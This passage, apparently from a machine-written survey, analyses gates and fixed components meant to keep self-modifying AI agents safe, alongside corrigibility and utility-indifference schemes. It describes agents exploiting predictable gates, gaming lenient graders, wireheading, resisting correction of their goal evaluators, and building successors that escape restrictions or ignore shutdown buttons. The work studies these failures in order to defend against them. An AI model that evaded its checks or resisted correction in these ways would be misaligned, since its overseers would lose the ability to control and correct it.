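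*The Self-Improvement Problem* acknowledges that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The construction also illustrates how a gate can fail in practice. An agent that can predict the gate's verdict can propose changes that exploit it, as a coding agent might after learning which tests its reviewer runs. Adding agents to the review does not help in general, because a single program can simulate all of them and their messages.

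### Searching, randomness and secrecy

An agent could make progress without a verdict on every change if it had a procedure that found an improvement whenever its list of proposals contained one. Theorem 2 rules out any procedure that always does this and never returns a change that isn't an improvement, even if the procedure can read the code that generates the list.

The proof uses a list whose first entry is a program q and whose other entries are all the current program p, with J(p) = 0. On input 0, q runs the search procedure on this list and outputs 0 if the procedure picks q, and 1 otherwise. If the procedure picks q, then q is no improvement. If it doesn't pick q, then q is an improvement, so the procedure has to return something, but every other entry is p, which is no improvement on itself.

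Random choices do not help either (Proposition 1). Suppose a gate flips coins, accepts every real improvement with a probability of at least 2/3, and accepts anything else with a probability of at most 1/3. If it reaches a verdict however the coins land, it can make only finitely many flips on any pair of programs. An ordinary program can then try every sequence of flips and calculate the probability of acceptance. For example, if six of the eight possible sequences of three flips lead to acceptance, the probability is 0.75. If this program accepted whenever the probability was at least 1/2, it would be a sound and complete gate that uses no randomness, which Theorem 1 rules out. This doesn't contradict the error budgets that statistical gates use, because those limit only false acceptances and allow any number of missed improvements.

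Designers could also hide the gate's code from the agent. The agent could then no longer construct q deliberately, but q would still exist, so the gate would still not be sound and complete for all programs. This protection would also weaken as the agent learned about the gate from each acceptance and rejection. A gate that keeps a record of earlier proposals is not sound and complete either, because for every state of that record there is some program it misjudges.

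These theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that the candidate can run. *The Self-Improvement Problem* treats this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the automated loop. But the theorems don't show that people can judge arbitrary code any better than a program can. A reviewer would still need to know whether A stops to tell whether the controller will open the valve.

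### What limits on time and proposals restore

The impossibility depends on programs that may run for any length of time. Theorem 3 instead fixes three limits in advance: T steps for running each program, B proposals, and a time limit for generating each proposal. A program's bounded score is 1 if the program outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A search procedure can then run the current program and the proposals, and return the first proposal with a higher bounded score than the current program. Any change it returns raises the bounded score, and it finds such a change if the B proposals include one and all of them are generated in time.

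With T = 1,000, 50 proposals and 200 steps to generate each, the search simulates at most 1,000 + 50 × 1,200 = 61,000 steps. The argument behind Theorems 1 and 2 no longer works, because a candidate that ran this search inside itself would need more than its 1,000 steps and would score 0. The limits can grow over time, provided the procedure can calculate them before it starts.

The result extends to agents that interact with an environment if there are finitely many actions and observations, the evaluation has a fixed length, the agent has limited computing time per round, and the procedure can calculate all probabilities and rewards exactly. Even then, the procedure can require an enormous amount of computation. A sensor with four possible readings can produce 4¹⁰ (about a million) different series of readings in ten rounds, and about 10¹⁸ in 30 rounds.

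#### How the bounded score can rise while the true score falls

A perfect gate for the bounded score can still approve changes that make the agent worse. Proposition 2 of *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves this with a chain of programs. In an example with six tasks and a time limit of 100 steps, the starting program, p₀, solves every task but waits 101 steps before giving each answer. Each update makes one slow answer fast and replaces another slow answer with a wrong one.

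| Program | Fast correct answers | Slow correct answers | Wrong answers | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gate accepts all three updates because each raises the bounded score by 1, but the true score falls from 6 to 3. The gate fails because it counts a slow answer as no answer. None of these programs refers to itself or is designed to deceive the gate.

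Whether this is a loss depends on the task. If an answer that takes more than 100 steps is worthless, the bounded score is the true score and the agent has improved. But a greenhouse robot that takes an extra second to plan the day's watering is still useful, and replacing it with one that waters half the plants would be a mistake. *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit. Here, a limit of 200 steps would show that p₀ was the best of the four. How much damage an agent could do by adapting to the schedule of these longer checks is an open question.

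A gate that tests only a limited number of inputs has a similar blind spot. Gumbau Mezquita proves that if a gate checks only a finite set of inputs, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, some program behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. If the set grows each round, the agent can extend its good behaviour to the new inputs and pass every time. The proof relies on the inputs being predictable. A few fresh random inputs would expose a program that fails on everything outside the fixed set, but probably not one that fails on one input in a million.

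### Sound gates and the agent that never changes

No gate can be both sound and complete, so designers have to choose which kind of error to allow. A gate can be sound by rejecting every change, or complete by accepting every change. McFadzean's gate and the Gödel machine's proof requirement both give up completeness.

A sound gate for a behavioural property must reject infinitely many harmless programs. If it wrongly rejected only finitely many, a programmer could list them as exceptions and make the gate perfect, which Rice's theorem rules out. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves a similar result for gates that accept any candidate with a valid proof of improvement, however long the proof. The agent can sometimes recover from a wrong rejection by rewriting the change in a form that is easier to check, because infinitely many programs have the same behaviour.

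In the worst case, the gate rejects everything and the agent stays as it is. McFadzean calls this a "capability ceiling, not a sovereignty breakdown". Whether the ceiling is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The agent can keep working and try again after a wrong rejection, but a wrong acceptance may permanently destroy the core. If the agent proposes a thousand useful changes, a gate that accepts only one in a hundred of them still lets about ten through. A strict gate is therefore a reasonable choice for an agent that already does its job well.

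A gate that rejects every change is a worse choice for an agent that needs to adapt. If the greenhouse switches from tomatoes to orchids, a robot that can't change its watering rules may kill every plant even though its core stays intact. Designers may also be tempted to loosen such a gate. They therefore need to show in advance that a gate accepts enough of the changes the agent is likely to need.

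The agent can raise the ceiling by improving the gate. McFadzean allows only extensions that keep the gate sound by construction and upgrades that come with a proof. Löb's theorem limits such proofs if the new gate relies on an equally strong proof system.

#### Measuring the ceiling in a small case

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, uses a small example to calculate how far a restriction reduces the number of programs an agent can reach. A program takes eight inputs, each 0 or 1, and combines them in pairs through a tree of seven nodes. Each node computes AND, OR or XOR, and all seven start as AND. An agent that may change any node can reach 3⁷ = 2,187 different programs. If it may change only the four nodes that read the inputs directly, it can reach 3⁴ = 81.

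One of the excluded programs outputs 1 whenever the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. If the first four are 1 and the last four are 0, it should output 1. But all three operations turn a pair of 0s into 0, so the half of the tree that reads the last four inputs produces 0, and the top node, which is still AND, outputs 0. The agent can't fix this without changing the top node.

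Better search found the right program sooner but did not change which programs the agent could reach, with or without the restriction. When the checker showed the agent an input on which its last attempt had failed, the average number of checks needed to find the right program fell from 1,094 to about 10 without the restriction, and from 41 to about 6 with it. The restriction excluded 96% of the programs but also made an undirected search much shorter, so it could help an agent whose target is among the remaining 81. The experiment used simple search procedures and no language model, so these percentages are weak evidence of how much a restriction would hinder a real coding agent.

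### Building only from approved operations

An agent could build its successors from parts that designers have already proved safe, rather than write arbitrary code for a gate to judge. Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose this approach in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Designers start with a finite set of models that provably have the desired property and a finite set of operations that provably preserve it. Any model the agent builds from these in finitely many steps also has the property. The agent can keep changing, because there are infinitely many such models.

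The gate checks only the text of the record of how the agent built its successor. It doesn't have to judge an arbitrary program, so Rice's theorem is not an obstacle.

The main example is the property of always stopping. A layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of simple calculations, so a network with finitely many layers always stops. A computer can then, in principle, use a "judge" program to check whether the network's output for each possible input is acceptable. This takes about a million checks for 20-bit inputs, but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300-bit inputs, which is impossible in practice.

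Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge while the system is in use and replacing any output it rejects with one it is known to accept. For example, this filter could replace a greenhouse controller's "open the main valve" with "do nothing". A controller that never opens the valve would behave exactly as before, apart from the extra running time. A gate that accepts only controllers with this filter rejects infinitely many harmless programs, but the agent loses no harmless behaviour.

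This works because a program can recognise the forbidden command before the robot carries it out. No one has a comparable judge for McFadzean's requirement that the successor keep its standards for interpreting its goals. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. They also concede that guaranteeing a system will stop makes its alignment checkable but doesn't make it aligned, and that designers could use the same method to build a provably misaligned system.

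Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system does not yield a guarantee for all of them. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950, no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure, and a self-modifying agent might turn into any finite system. This is a good objection to a gate that examines each arbitrary successor from scratch. But an agent limited to approved operations can turn into only some systems, and the proof that each operation preserves the property covers all of them. Gumbau Mezquita also grants in the same paper that the theorem about self-modification may not apply to an agent with a small, fixed set of permitted transformations, though this restriction would make the agent less capable. The claim that only unchanging systems can have a lasting certificate is therefore too strong.

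### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

This approach depends on the operations preserving the property, and an operation can fail to do so even if every part has it. If two programs always stop, running one after the other also always stops, but repeating one of them until some condition holds may never stop. Melo and colleagues give the example of an agent that calls a language model in a loop. The agent may run forever even though each call must stop after a fixed number of steps. They restore the guarantee with a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

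A judge that looks at one output at a time has a similar weakness. It may correctly approve "water for one minute" and then approve it 600 times in a row, which floods the greenhouse. To prevent this, the judge has to take earlier outputs into account.

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one. The proof needs only two capabilities, a forbidden outcome, and a rule that the two capabilities together produce that outcome. Suppose the greenhouse has an alarm that closes the main valve when water reaches the floor. A robot that can either switch off the alarm or open the valve, but not both, causes no flood. A robot that can do both can flood the greenhouse.

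A gate that compares each change with the original robot will approve both changes. It must instead compare each change with the robot as modified by the changes already accepted. The gate will then approve whichever change comes first and reject the other. This keeps the greenhouse dry, but the robot gets the capability that was proposed first, which may not be the more useful one.

In Spera's model, taking a capability away from a safe agent never makes it unsafe. But a robot can become unsafe by losing its flood alarm, so designers who use the model have to list "can run without an alarm" as a separate capability.

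Spera also examined 900 recorded runs of AI systems that use several tools and found that 42.6% included a step that needed more than one capability at once. Such combinations are therefore common, but this figure does not measure how many are dangerous.

Checking components separately can sometimes guarantee the safety of the whole, so Spera's conclusion that it never can is too broad. Separate checks are enough for programs that always stop and run one after another. They are also enough for rewrites that provably leave every output unchanged, since a chain of such rewrites does the same. Designers have to prove, for each property and each way of combining parts, that the combination preserves the property. In Spera's model, checking a particular set of capabilities is fast once the designers have listed all the rules for what capabilities produce together. If they overlook the rule about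 the alarm and the valve, the check will approve the robot that can flood the greenhouse.

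## Is it enough to keep one part of the agent fixed?

Designers who cannot judge arbitrary code can still check whether a component has changed. If a fixed component uses the original goal to select every later change, the agent might keep that goal while the rest of it improves.

### A fixed judge around replaceable programs

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel sketched this idea in a blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010). The title comes from a friend's remark that a self-modifying agent needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch from outside and keep reminding it of its original goals. Goertzel's *GOLEM* (2014) presented the design as the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. It is a "meta-architecture" because designers can wrap it around many different AI systems.

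The version in Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) has four programs that the agent may replace:

- the *Operating Program*, which chooses the agent's actions;
- the *Predictor*, which estimates how likely a given operating program is to lead to a given future;
- the *Searcher*, which looks for new programs;
- the *Memory Manager*, which decides what to store in a database of the agent's history and what to delete.

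Four other parts can stay fixed:

- the *Goal Evaluator*, which scores every possible future, including the agent's own internal state in that future;
- the *Tester*, which checks how well a Predictor would have forecast the recorded past;
- the *Metaprogram*, which uses the Searcher to find replacements and installs the best;
- the structure of the database, though not its contents.

The Metaprogram installs the operating program P with the highest expected score,

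Σ Pr(W | P) × G(W),

where the sum runs over possible futures W, Pr(W | P) comes from the Predictor and G(W) from the Goal Evaluator. Suppose a greenhouse robot's Goal Evaluator gives 1 to a season that ends with healthy plants, 0.4 to one that kills half of them and 0 to a flood. The Predictor expects the current program to keep the plants healthy with probability 0.7 and to kill half of them otherwise, so the program scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82. A candidate with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 for the three outcomes scores 0.87, and the Metaprogram installs it.

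If the real chance of a flood is 30% and the chance of healthy plants only 65%, the candidate's correct value is 0.67 and the robot has made itself worse. The Tester is meant to reject Predictors that make such mistakes, but it can only compare them with past data, and those data are not fixed as the Tester is. If a Memory Manager deletes old records of floods to save space, a Predictor that ignores floods will look accurate, even though no fixed component has changed.

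#### What Goertzel argued and what he left unproved

Goertzel calls an agent steadfast if it pursues the same goals over a long period. In 2010 he conjectured that his design is steadfast if its goal includes preserving the architecture itself. He thought one could very likely prove this, assuming that the Goal Evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He had worked out only part of a proof when he published the idea. The 2014 paper gives "an informal but careful argument", and the 2021 account still describes only a sketch of a formal argument.

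GOLEM also gives the agent a preference for preserving the parts it can't rewrite, because the Operating Program acts in the world and could persuade someone to replace the hardware. The constraint on rewriting covers the agent's direct edits to itself, and the preference is supposed to cover everything else.

An agent can wirehead itself even if its architecture and Goal Evaluator stay the same, because its Predictor can be wrong. Goertzel argued otherwise when a commenter on the blog post wanted a proof that the agent wouldn't wirehead itself. He replied that it could do so only by modifying its architecture or its Goal Evaluator, so a proof that both stay the same would be enough. The Goal Evaluator scores futures rather than sensor readings, so it should give no credit for a wet sensor in dry soil. But if the database contains only readings, a Predictor that predicts wet soil whenever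 the sensor is wet will pass the Tester's check, and the robot will expect to reach its goal by soaking the sensor.

The first assumption also hides most of the difficulty. If designers build the Goal Evaluator on the same plan as the rest of the agent, it needs its own evaluator, which Goertzel calls the Chinese Grandparent. The chain of evaluators has to end with something different, such as a person or hard-wired code. Goertzel concluded that preserving a formally defined goal is probably not that hard under fairly limited restrictions. He thought it much harder to build an evaluator that updates the goal as the world changes while keeping to the goal's original spirit.

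### Staying in operation is not a safeguard

GOLEM's fixed parts need something to keep the agent from overwriting them. The difficulty of overwriting running code might offer some protection. If an update routine of 100 instructions starts replacing itself from the top, then once 40 have been replaced, the processor is running a mixture of old and new code, which will probably crash. A running program therefore can't replace itself with just any code in a single step and keep running.

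The kernel-handoff lemma of Zhang and colleagues shows that three steps, each leaving a viable program, are enough to install any kernel, meaning the program's working code. Running code cannot overwrite itself arbitrarily, but this restriction does not keep the kernel fixed. The kernel also need not contain anything the program's designers want to protect.

A hypothetical software update shows how this is possible. First, the old kernel writes a copy of the new kernel and a small loader into unused memory. It then passes control to the loader, which can safely overwrite the old kernel with the new one because the loader is stored elsewhere. Finally, the loader passes control to the new kernel, which can erase the loader. The machine has working code at every stage, and none of the original kernel is left at the end.

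A rule that the agent must keep running after every change doesn't rule out any final kernel, including one with a different goal, no gate and no flood alarm. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, the requirement that a new version can still edit code keeps the search going but doesn't preserve the agent's aims. To protect something, designers have to specify the property that each change must preserve, or put the component where the agent can't write to it, such as on a separate machine.

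### Perrier's argument about identity

The loader in this example has to stay unchanged while it copies the new kernel. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, holds that in every modification, whatever makes the change must stay unmodified at least while the change takes place. Perrier calls the stable structure outside the operation a supplement, a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida.

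It is plausible that something must stay fixed during every change, but it need not be the same thing each time, so this doesn't guarantee that any part is permanent. For example, the old kernel can stay fixed while it writes a loader, and the loader can stay fixed while it replaces the old kernel, but both are gone by the end.

Perrier's main question is what happens to the agent's identity when it can also modify the machinery by which it tells things apart, including itself from other systems. Perrier represents three operations on the agent's states:

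- U, the update, which modifies the agent;
- D, discrimination, which draws distinctions between states;
- R, self-representation, which gives the agent's description of itself.

Two operations U and D commute if their order makes no difference. The expression [U, D] = UD − DU measures how far they are from commuting, and is zero if they commute. If U is the operation that updates the agent, a supplement for U is anything that commutes with U, because the update leaves the supplement unchanged.

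Perrier's Theorem 1 assumes that R is a combination of D and operations that commute with U. It then states that

[U, R] = A₁[U, D]B₁ + A₂[U, D]B₂ + …,

for some operations A₁, B₁ and so on. In plain words, if an update disturbs the distinctions an agent draws, it also disturbs any self-description built from them, unless the effects happen to cancel out.

Suppose the robot identifies itself by a label, A or B, and an update swaps the labels. Reading the label and then updating gives a different result from updating first, so D and U don't commute. If the robot's self-description is simply its label, the update changes the description too. The update leaves the description unchanged if the description is the same for A and B. For instance, if the robot codes A as 1 and B as −1 but describes itself by the square of the code, the description is 1 both before and after the swap.

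The theorem also assumes that the operations are linear, meaning they act separately on each state in a weighted mixture. This is a mild assumption because any rule that gives each state a successor extends to mixtures in this way. The assumption that R depends on D in the required form is stronger, and designers would have to check it for their particular agent.

#### When an identity survives

For Perrier, an agent has an unconditional identity if some property that sorts its states into two kinds commutes with all three operations. Otherwise its identity is supplemental, so it counts as the same agent only relative to an outside choice of what matters. Ordinary software already depends on such choices, since its owners decide which program is the current version of which by keeping source-control records and cryptographic signatures.

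A corollary shows that a property can commute with both U and D only if it also commutes with [U, D]. Perrier notes that a generic property will fail this test, but designers can choose one that passes. Suppose the robot has a flood alarm that either works or is broken, and that neither swapping nor reading the labels affects it. Then "the alarm works" commutes with all three, and the robot has an unconditional identity by Perrier's definition, even though U and D don't commute.

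Theorem 1 therefore shows that a self-description built from an agent's means of telling things apart is a poor anchor if the agent can modify those means. It doesn't show that the agent's identity disappears as soon as it can do so. Designers who want the alarm to survive should protect the alarm itself, whether or not the robot still counts as the same agent. If the robot can also rewrite the test for a working alarm, they need another test that it can't rewrite, which leads back to Goertzel's series of parents and grandparents. Perrier likewise cites the observation that anyone who builds a Gödel machine must either accept an endless loop of evaluators or declare one of them fixed.

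### Fixed parts in working systems

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can rewrite its "genome", which consists of its prompts, tools, skills and memory. The agent can't write to the "kernel", which contains the graders, the hidden test data, the spending limits and the gate. A component belongs in the kernel if being able to modify it would let the agent change its own grade.

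Another agent proposes edits to the genome. The gate rejects any edit that touches a file outside the genome, alters any byte of a kernel file or changes more than 12 files. If an edit passes these checks, the edited version must do about as well as the current one on two sets of tasks and cost at most 1.5 times as much. A person must review any edit that raises the score by more than 0.3, presumably because such a large gain is suspicious. The gate treats a drop of up to 0.03 as noise, so small losses can build up over successive edits, a problem called bio-creep.

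Ganesan tested this arrangement but proved nothing about it, and the test included only one gated attempt at self-modification. The agent tried to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, and the gate rejected it on cost. This is little evidence of whether the gate would stop an agent that was trying to get around it. More concerning, agents gamed lenient graders four times during the search for solutions, usually within a single round, and didn't need to edit the graders to do so.

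In a fully autonomous mode, an agent also writes the grader for a new problem. The kernel tries the grader on known cases, a second agent tries to fool it, and a third checks the final result without seeing it. In one of three such runs, the score favored worse results and none of these checks caught the mistake, so the kernel enforced a wrong standard even though it was intact.

#### A proof about a model and tests of the code

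The system in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* keeps the route from a decision to an action fixed. A component called the control ring checks each proposed action and issues a single-use token for each one it approves. The parts that act on the world reject any action without a valid token. Non-bypass is the property that no action can bypass the ring.

A program checked non-bypass in all 291 states that a simplified model of the system can reach. To show that the program could find faults, the developer also gave it deliberately broken models. It found a four-step way around the ring in one and a five-step way to use a token twice in another.

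The evidence that the model matches the running code comes from tests. The developer replayed a million artificial but legal records of the system's behaviour through the model, which accepted all of them, and one handmade record of a bypass, which it rejected. If the code contained a second path to the greenhouse valve that the model lacked, the exhaustive check would miss it, and a replay would reveal it only if some record included an action that used that path. In another test, the system blocked all 432 attempts to trigger actions through malicious instructions. This is good evidence about those attacks, but a different attack could still succeed.

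The system can also change its own policy. It can tighten the rules by itself, but a person must approve any change that loosens them. This protects against an agent that would remove its own restrictions, though a greenhouse robot that kept tightening its rules could end up unable to water anything. A separate check covered all 72 inputs that the self-improvement gate can receive in its model. On real hardware, a small language model improved from 20% to 70% accuracy under this gate, which rejected a candidate that had only become more confident. This test shows that a fixed gate can leave room for a large improvement.

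#### Proofs about the code that runs

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, go further towards verifying the actual program. L3M is an Amazon system for running agents, written in Lean, a language for both writing programs and proving facts about them. Agents add their own tools to L3M, but each tool must declare the permissions it needs, and the system admits the tool only if the agent already has those permissions.

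Eisenach and colleagues prove that an admitted tool directly names only approved operations. They trust, without proof, the software that translates the tool's code and the components that supply the operations. Another theorem shows that L3M creates a permission token only if the agent has the corresponding permission. The build process prevents anyone from forging a token, but no theorem establishes this. They also prove that the text of a file path cannot lead outside the agent's folders, and leave links that point elsewhere to a check at run time.

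These theorems limit what an agent can do but don't ensure that it acts well. If the robot has permission to open the main valve, its new tool may open the valve at the wrong time. The permissions an agent gives to agents it creates raise further questions.

### What a fixed part makes easier and what it costs

*Chinese Parent Theorem* recommends first proving results for agents with some fixed structure, then relaxing the assumptions. This is sensible because if every version of an agent faces the same gate, designers can analyse the gate once and apply the result to each change. They also avoid part of the Löbian obstacle, since no version has to prove that a new, equally strong gate is trustworthy.

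A proof about only the fixed parts is easier, but it covers less of the agent. GOLEM's replaceable Predictor, for example, might contain a planning process with aims that nobody chose, and the Tester would keep that Predictor as long as it predicted past events well. A theorem about the fixed parts must either rule out such a process or show that it does no harm.

#### How far a fixed part limits improvement

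Zhang and colleagues describe a classification of self-improvement by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed algorithmic framework and inevitably brings diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement also raises the ability to improve, and may have no limit. On this view, keeping one part of the agent fixed seems to limit how much it can improve.

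GOLEM doesn't fit neatly into either class. Its Metaprogram never changes, but it can install a better Searcher, which can then find better programs, including still better Searchers. However, the agent cannot make improvements that its fixed evaluation components fail to detect. If the greenhouse has never had a frost, a Predictor that models frost correctly scores no higher for it in the Tester, and may lose to one that is slightly better at forecasting sunny days. How much this matters depends on how good the evaluation components are, and a crude test of past accuracy is a poor way to evaluate programs for an agent that will face new situations.

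#### Who may correct the fixed part

The more serious drawback is that the agent can't repair a mistake in its fixed part. People can still repair it if "fixed" means only that the agent may not change it. Ganesan, for example, added new search strategies to the Infinity Machine by hand three times. These were kernel changes under the system's own rules, and they shaped later results. This division of labour works, but some of the improvement then comes from the operator.

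A fixed architecture is also harder to maintain when a capable agent wants to preserve it, as GOLEM is meant to. Such an agent, like the realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues, has a reason to resist corrections such as replacing a faulty Goal Evaluator. The designers could write an exception for authorised corrections, but the agent would then have to value the exception properly, and the fixed architecture does not ensure that it will.

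Goertzel himself has doubts about permanent restrictions. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, he contrasts fixed GOLEM with an adaptive version in which every part may change. He grants that the fixed version seems better suited to safety proofs, but finds it peculiar to constrain an advanced system forever by the requirements of a much less advanced one. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) looks for stability in metagoals, which are goals about how the agent's goals may change. One metagoal requires every self-modification to reduce the agent's distance from its intended goals. If each change removed a tenth of the remaining distance, about 12% of the original distance would be left after 20 changes.

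#### Damage that no gate sees

Goertzel argues in *Goals That Grow Back* that even a perfect gate lets values wear away through forgetting, data corruption and quiet tampering. He proposes that the agent store the memories and connections from which it could rebuild a damaged value, along with rules for repairing it. Repair isn't enough either, because one approved change that is too large can destroy both the value and everything needed to restore it.

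Whether the two together work depends on how fast repair is compared with damage. In an invented example, a reading of 0 means that a value is fully intact, and each change and the wear around it together add 0.1 to the reading. If repair halves the reading between changes, an agent that starts at 0 never exceeds 0.2. If repair removes only 0.08 each time, the reading rises by 0.02 per change and eventually passes any limit, even though no single change looks worse than the others. Goertzel's gate would therefore measure the damage before each decision, and might refuse a change while the agent is still recovering from an earlier one but accept the same change once it has recovered.

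This lets an agent change more than fixed GOLEM does, but it still needs a protected part. Repair competes with the agent's other processes for computing resources, so an attacker could destroy a value without touching it by depriving the repair process of those resources. Goertzel would have a higher level of the system guarantee repair a minimum share. He has worked out the mathematics and a plan for building the system, but he has not yet run the experiments to measure how much damage a real agent's values can survive.

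## Does a restriction survive when the agent builds a successor?

A fixed gate checks the changes an agent makes to itself, but some of the agent's other actions can put a new agent in its place. Suppose the greenhouse robot may not edit its flood alarm. It could still write a second watering program with no alarm and give that program control of the valves, hire an outside company to run the greenhouse with the company's software, or tell its maintenance technician that the alarm is faulty. In each case the robot obeys the rule about editing, but the greenhouse may still end up without an alarm.

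Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. One of their requirements is that people can still correct the agent or shut it down after it has modified itself or built new systems, so a corrigible agent may create only agents that are also corrigible.

### A condition under which a restriction lasts

Let S(A) be the set of agents that agent A may choose as its successor, and let P be the property the designers want to keep, such as a working flood alarm. The restriction on A is closed if every agent B in S(A) meets two conditions:

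1. B has P.
2. S(B) is a subset of S(A), so B may choose only successors that A could have chosen.

Suppose the first agent, A₀, has P and a closed restriction, and each agent Aₙ picks its successor Aₙ₊₁ from its own set, S(Aₙ). Then every later agent has P, by induction. If S(Aₙ) lies inside S(A₀), as it does for n = 0, then Aₙ₊₁ is in S(A₀). It therefore has P by condition 1, and S(Aₙ₊₁) lies inside S(A₀) by condition 2, so the same argument applies to the next agent.

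Condition 1 is not enough by itself. Suppose A may choose B or C, which both have alarms, but B may choose D, which has none. The alarm can then disappear in two steps. The sets also have to contain whole successors instead of edits, because an edit such as "delete routine 12" might remove an old log file from one version and the alarm from the next.

Condition 2 is stricter than it needs to be, because it prevents later agents from adopting a design that A₀ could not have chosen. Designers could instead allow a new design if it has P and imposes the same requirement on its own successors. The induction still works, but a gate then has to check designs that nobody listed in advance, so it faces the limits on judging arbitrary code and on trusting a successor's logic.

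The proof holds whatever the agents want, so an agent that would gain by losing its alarm keeps it as reliably as any other. But the proof assumes that every new agent comes from the current agent's set S, and ordinary actions break this assumption. Suppose the robot emails its watering program to a neighbouring greenhouse to get help with a bug, and the neighbour installs the program without the alarm. The new agent didn't come from S, even though the robot wasn't trying to get around the restriction.

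Designers could treat every action that might produce or alter an agent as a choice of successor. This would cover almost any action, since even a robot spilling a bucket can damage a controller. The gate would have to predict the effects of everything the robot does, and a strict gate would block all of its actions. Designers could instead reduce the number of possible actions. If the robot can only open and close three valves and has no network connection, they may be able to list every way it could affect its own replacement. This doesn't help with an agent that writes software or deals with people, because the actions that make it useful can also produce successors.

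### Making an agent indifferent to correction

If designers can't block every route to an unrestricted successor, they can try to remove the agent's reasons for taking one. A goal-preserving agent resists correction because it expects correction to reduce its utility. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed compensating the agent for exactly that loss.

In Armstrong's scenario, a person holds a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. An AI that knows this has a reason to take control of the explosives or the person before it defects. Armstrong proposes changing the AI's utility function so that it values destruction and survival equally. The designers can do this without understanding the AI's goals or defining defection.

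The method relies on a random event X, such as a quantum measurement. As Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, described a shutdown button of this kind, the signal travels along a wire to a point where X either lets it through or blocks it. If u is the original utility function, the new value of a world ω in which the signal gets through is

v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

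Here E₁ is the set of worlds where the history up to X is the same as in ω and the signal gets through. E₀ is the set of worlds with that same history where X blocks the signal. U is the probability-weighted average utility of a set of worlds. All other worlds keep their original value.

Suppose the greenhouse robot expects a utility of 8 from the rest of the season if it keeps running. If it shuts down, it gets 2 with rain and 0 without, with equal probability, for an average of 1. The compensation is 8 − 1 = 7, which raises the two shutdown outcomes to 9 and 7, with an average of 8. The robot is now indifferent between shutting down and running, though it still prefers rain after a shutdown.

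Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the operators will press the button, and the robot can cut the wire with a penalty of 1. Under the original function, leaving the wire alone is worth about 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6 and cutting it is worth 7, so the robot cuts it. Under the new function, leaving it alone is worth 8 and cutting it is still worth 7.

The designers can make a blocked signal as unlikely as they like, so the button works in practice. Armstrong proves that this probability does not affect what the agent does before X. The agent acts as if X will always block the signal, although it has no false beliefs about the button.

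That can make the robot take bad gambles. Suppose it can delay all its watering until the end of the season, a plan worth 9 if the robot is still running then and 0 if it isn't. With a 20% chance of shutdown, this plan has an expected value of 7.2, less than a plan that yields 8 either way. The compensated robot values the delayed plan at 9, so it chooses that one.

Armstrong later adapted the method to changes of goal. If the operators replace the function u with a new one, w, the agent's score becomes

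w − E(w | switch) + E(u | no switch),

plus a constant left over from earlier switches. The designers who want to stop their robot from watering cacti could use this. If the robot expects 8 by its old function without the switch and 6 by its new function after it, its expected score after the switch is 6 − 6 + 8 = 8. It gains nothing by blocking the switch or by encouraging it, and it pursues the new function afterwards. Until then it pursues only the old one. Armstrong acknowledges that such an agent will give up anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain now. The day before the switch, the robot would drown every cactus in the greenhouse if that raised its old score slightly.

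### Why an indifferent agent does not pass the trait on

Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong as a co-author, studied a similar scheme in a simple model. The agent acts, observes whether someone has pressed its shutdown button, and acts again. It has a normal utility function, U_N, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The aim is to combine them into one function under which the agent:

- shuts down if someone presses the button;
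- has no reason to prevent a press;
- has no reason to cause one;
- builds successors only insofar as they also obey the button;
- otherwise pursues U_N.

A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to set correctly. If it is too low, the agent will accept a loss to keep people from pressing the shutdown button (Theorem 1). If it is too high, the agent will accept a loss to get the button pressed (Theorem 2), and may deliberately do harm so that people shut it down.

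Soares and colleagues therefore let the reward depend on the agent's first action, a. If someone presses the button, the agent receives U_S plus

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

With this compensation, the agent shuts down after a button press (Theorem 3). It will not accept any loss in U_N, however small, just to change the chance of a press (Theorem 4). Until it observes the button, it acts exactly like an agent that pursues U_N and believes nobody will press the button (Theorem 5).

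The requirement about successors fails completely. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. The agent can make the machines stop safely when someone presses the button, with a little extra programming. The following table uses invented numbers, in which the extra work counts as a loss of 0.01 and machines that ignore the button do enormous damage.

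| Machine software | Value if nobody presses | U_S after a press | Compensation | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 7.99 | 5 | 2.99 | 7.99 |
| Ignores the button | 8 | −1,000 | 1,008 | **8** |

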